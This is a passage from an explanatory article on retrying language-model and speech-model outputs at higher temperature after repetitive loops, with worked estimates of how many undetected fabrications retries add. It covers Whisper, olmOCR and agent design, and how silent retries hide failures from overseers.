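The researchers looked for invented text by transcribing the same recordings twice and comparing the results, because invented text often changed between runs. This makes it more likely that retries played a role, since a first attempt at T = 0 should give nearly the same text each time, whereas a retry samples at random. But OpenAI may have changed its service between the runs, and small differences in computation can sometimes alter text even at T = 0. The comparison could also miss invented text that stayed the same, which is the kind most likely to come from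 first attempts.

Silence and retries could also work together, if a pause makes the first attempt repetitive or improbable and the resulting retry produces an invented sentence. No known study has separated their effects by transcribing the same recordings with retries on and off. The test would be fairly easy with the published version of Whisper, because it records the final temperature for each passage. Researchers could check whether invented sentences are more common in passages accepted above T = 0. Since difficult audio triggers more retries, they would also need to check what Whisper writes for the same passages when it cannot retry.

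### Retries in document readers

The Allen Institute for AI uses a similar procedure in olmOCR, which converts scanned pages and PDF files into text. Newer versions start at a low temperature and raise it when a page fails, for example because the model repeats itself and never finishes. If every attempt fails, olmOCR can use a simpler program that extracts any text already stored in the PDF. It discards a document if too many of its pages fail.

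A document reader's output is easier to check than a chatbot's because someone can compare it with the page. The stored text in a PDF may be badly ordered or missing, but a program that copies it will not invent a fluent paragraph. If the system stops using the language model for a page, it can use the stored text instead of leaving the page empty.

Retries can cause more harm when the program treats an honest answer as a failure. Suppose a model declines to answer an unanswerable question 80 percent of the time and fabricates an answer the other 20 percent. A program that rejects every refusal and tries up to five times will end up with a fabrication 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Advice on Google's older reference page could have this effect. It suggests a higher temperature when a response is too generic, too short or a "fallback response", such as a refusal, though that may be the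 right response to a question with no answer.

### What a retry costs

An example shows how many hidden errors a retry might add. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions and loops on 140 of them at T = 0. This is close to the worst rate that Roig measured on long documents. The system reruns these 140 questions with random sampling, and every rerun finishes. A share f of the new answers is false, and a share d of the false ones is caught by a reader or a program. The number of undetected errors is then

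140 × f × (1 − d)

The table assumes that the system withholds every false answer it catches and wrongly withholds no correct ones.

| Policy | Correct answers | False answers caught | False answers undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return an error message | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retry, f = 25%, d = 20% | 105 | 7 | 28 |
| Retry, f = 25%, d = 80% | 105 | 28 | 7 |
| Retry, f = 50%, d = 20% | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| Retry, f = 50%, d = 80% | 70 | 56 | 14 |

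The better policy depends on how much harm an undetected error does. With f = 25 percent and d = 20 percent, the retries give 3.75 correct answers for each undetected error, so they are worthwhile if that error does less harm than 3.75 correct answers do good. In the table, the ratio is 15 to 1 in the best case and 1.25 to 1 in the worst.

The value of f is probably higher than the model's usual error rate. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, most models looped more on harder problems, so retried questions are likely to be harder than average. A developer who estimates f from all answers would then underestimate the number of new errors. The only safe way to measure f is to check a sample of the retried answers.

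Detection may also be worse than it looks from outside. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, describe a system that uses a language model to interpret data from heating and cooling equipment. They warn that hallucinations there tend to follow the conventions of the field, so they look credible to reviewers who have no independent way to check them. They also give a formula for the share of answers that end up correct:

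share correct = V + (1 − V) × P

Here P is the chance that the model is right, and V is the share of answers that someone checks. We assume that a check always finds an error and corrects it. With P = 0.75 and V = 0.2, 80 percent of the answers are correct and 28 of 140 are wrong. The second row of the table has the same number of undetected errors, because checking a fifth of the answers catches a fifth of the errors. Real checks miss some errors, so V would have to be higher to reach the same result.

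An automatic detector also withholds some correct answers. If it flags a quarter of them, like the detector with an AUROC of 0.79 in the earlier example, it withholds about 26 of the 105 correct answers.

The error message avoids only the errors that retries add. If 10 percent of the other 860 answers are false and the system catches a fifth of those, about 69 errors go undetected even without retries. Retrying raises the total to 97 in the second row, but most of these errors still come from answers that never looped.

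Developers can also make the retry stricter. Freeman and colleagues tested a procedure that repeats a question until two successive answers are similar enough, up to a limit of five attempts. The model that wrote the answers also judged them, and it chose the final answer over the first in 75 of 100 trials. The procedure returned the last answer even if no two successive answers had agreed. For factual questions, returning an error in that case would be safer.

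### Choices by use

In answers to short factual questions, repetitive loops are rare and a wrong name or date can do harm, so greedy decoding is a reasonable default if the model's provider allows it and does not warn against it for that model. If the provider fixes the temperature at 1.0, the system can sample several answers and compare their meanings, as in semantic entropy. When the answers disagree, the system can look for a source or tell the user that it has no reliable answer.

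Questions about long documents are more likely to cause loops. T = 0 was often the most accurate setting in Roig's tests, but it also produced the most unfinished answers. A program can start at T = 0 and rerun only the answers that fail, which keeps any gain in accuracy for the answers that finish. This also raises d if the program requires each retried answer to quote the passage it relies on and checks that the passage exists. The choice of model matters more, though, because fabrication rates differed far more between models than between temperatures.

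Random sampling is the obvious choice for fiction, because a repeated sentence ruins the text while a made-up name is usually not a fault. If the output gets stuck in a loop, retrying has little downside beyond the extra time. The same settings are less suitable for a biography or a travel guide, even if the writer wants a lively style, because readers will take the details as true.

An unattended agent carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one, so no one is there to catch an error before the next step. Freeman and colleagues observed that when one agent in their system handled several analyses in a single request, a mistake in an early analysis spread to later ones and produced a consistent but wrong incident report.

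For such agents, a loop that stops the work is often less harmful than a retry that lets it continue from a false claim. A cautious design would allow retries for steps that a program can test, such as code that must pass checks. For an action that cannot be undone, such as a payment, it would stop and ask a person. The design also needs to detect loops that span several steps, because an agent can keep calling the same tool without repeating any text within one response. Google claims that Gemini 3.6 Flash has fewer "execution loops" than its predecessor, but that does not justify removing the limit on the number of steps.

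### Visible failures and oversight

Even if a looping answer is worthless, it shows an overseer that the request failed. Several loops on similar requests may reveal a wider weakness, such as documents that are too long for the model. If automatic retries produce fluent answers to all 140 looping questions, a manager who reads only the final output will see no sign of these failures.

Developers have good reasons not to leave every failure in place. A service that returns nothing for 14 percent of requests may be unusable, and people may replace it with one that always answers but is no more accurate. Missing output can also be dangerous, since a deaf person who relies on live captions may miss a warning if the captions stop. Operators may learn to ignore an alarm that sounds often.

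A lack of loops is also poor evidence that the remaining answers are true, since greedy decoding invents facts too. An overseer who treated loops as the main sign of trouble would miss most of the errors in the example above.

Software that stores a model's output without checking it can miss even a loop, which a person reading the text would notice. In a report on Google's developer forum titled *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer described reasoning loops in 3 to 5 percent of requests when sending more than 100 at a time. The model used up its token limit, and the system then returned the unfinished reasoning as if it were the final answer. One developer's account is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why a program should check the recorded reason the model stopped, which Google's system provides, and test the text for repetition.

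A system can retry without hiding the first failure by saving the looping text, counting retries, and telling the user when an answer came from a second attempt. In the example with f = 25 percent, the 140 retried answers contain 35 false ones, while the other 860 contain 86. The retried answers are 14 percent of all answers but contain 29 percent of the false ones, so an overseer with limited time would find about twice as many errors per answer by checking them first as by checking answers at random. Whisper already stores the temperature used for each passage, which is enough to identify retried passages, but the plain transcript does not include it.
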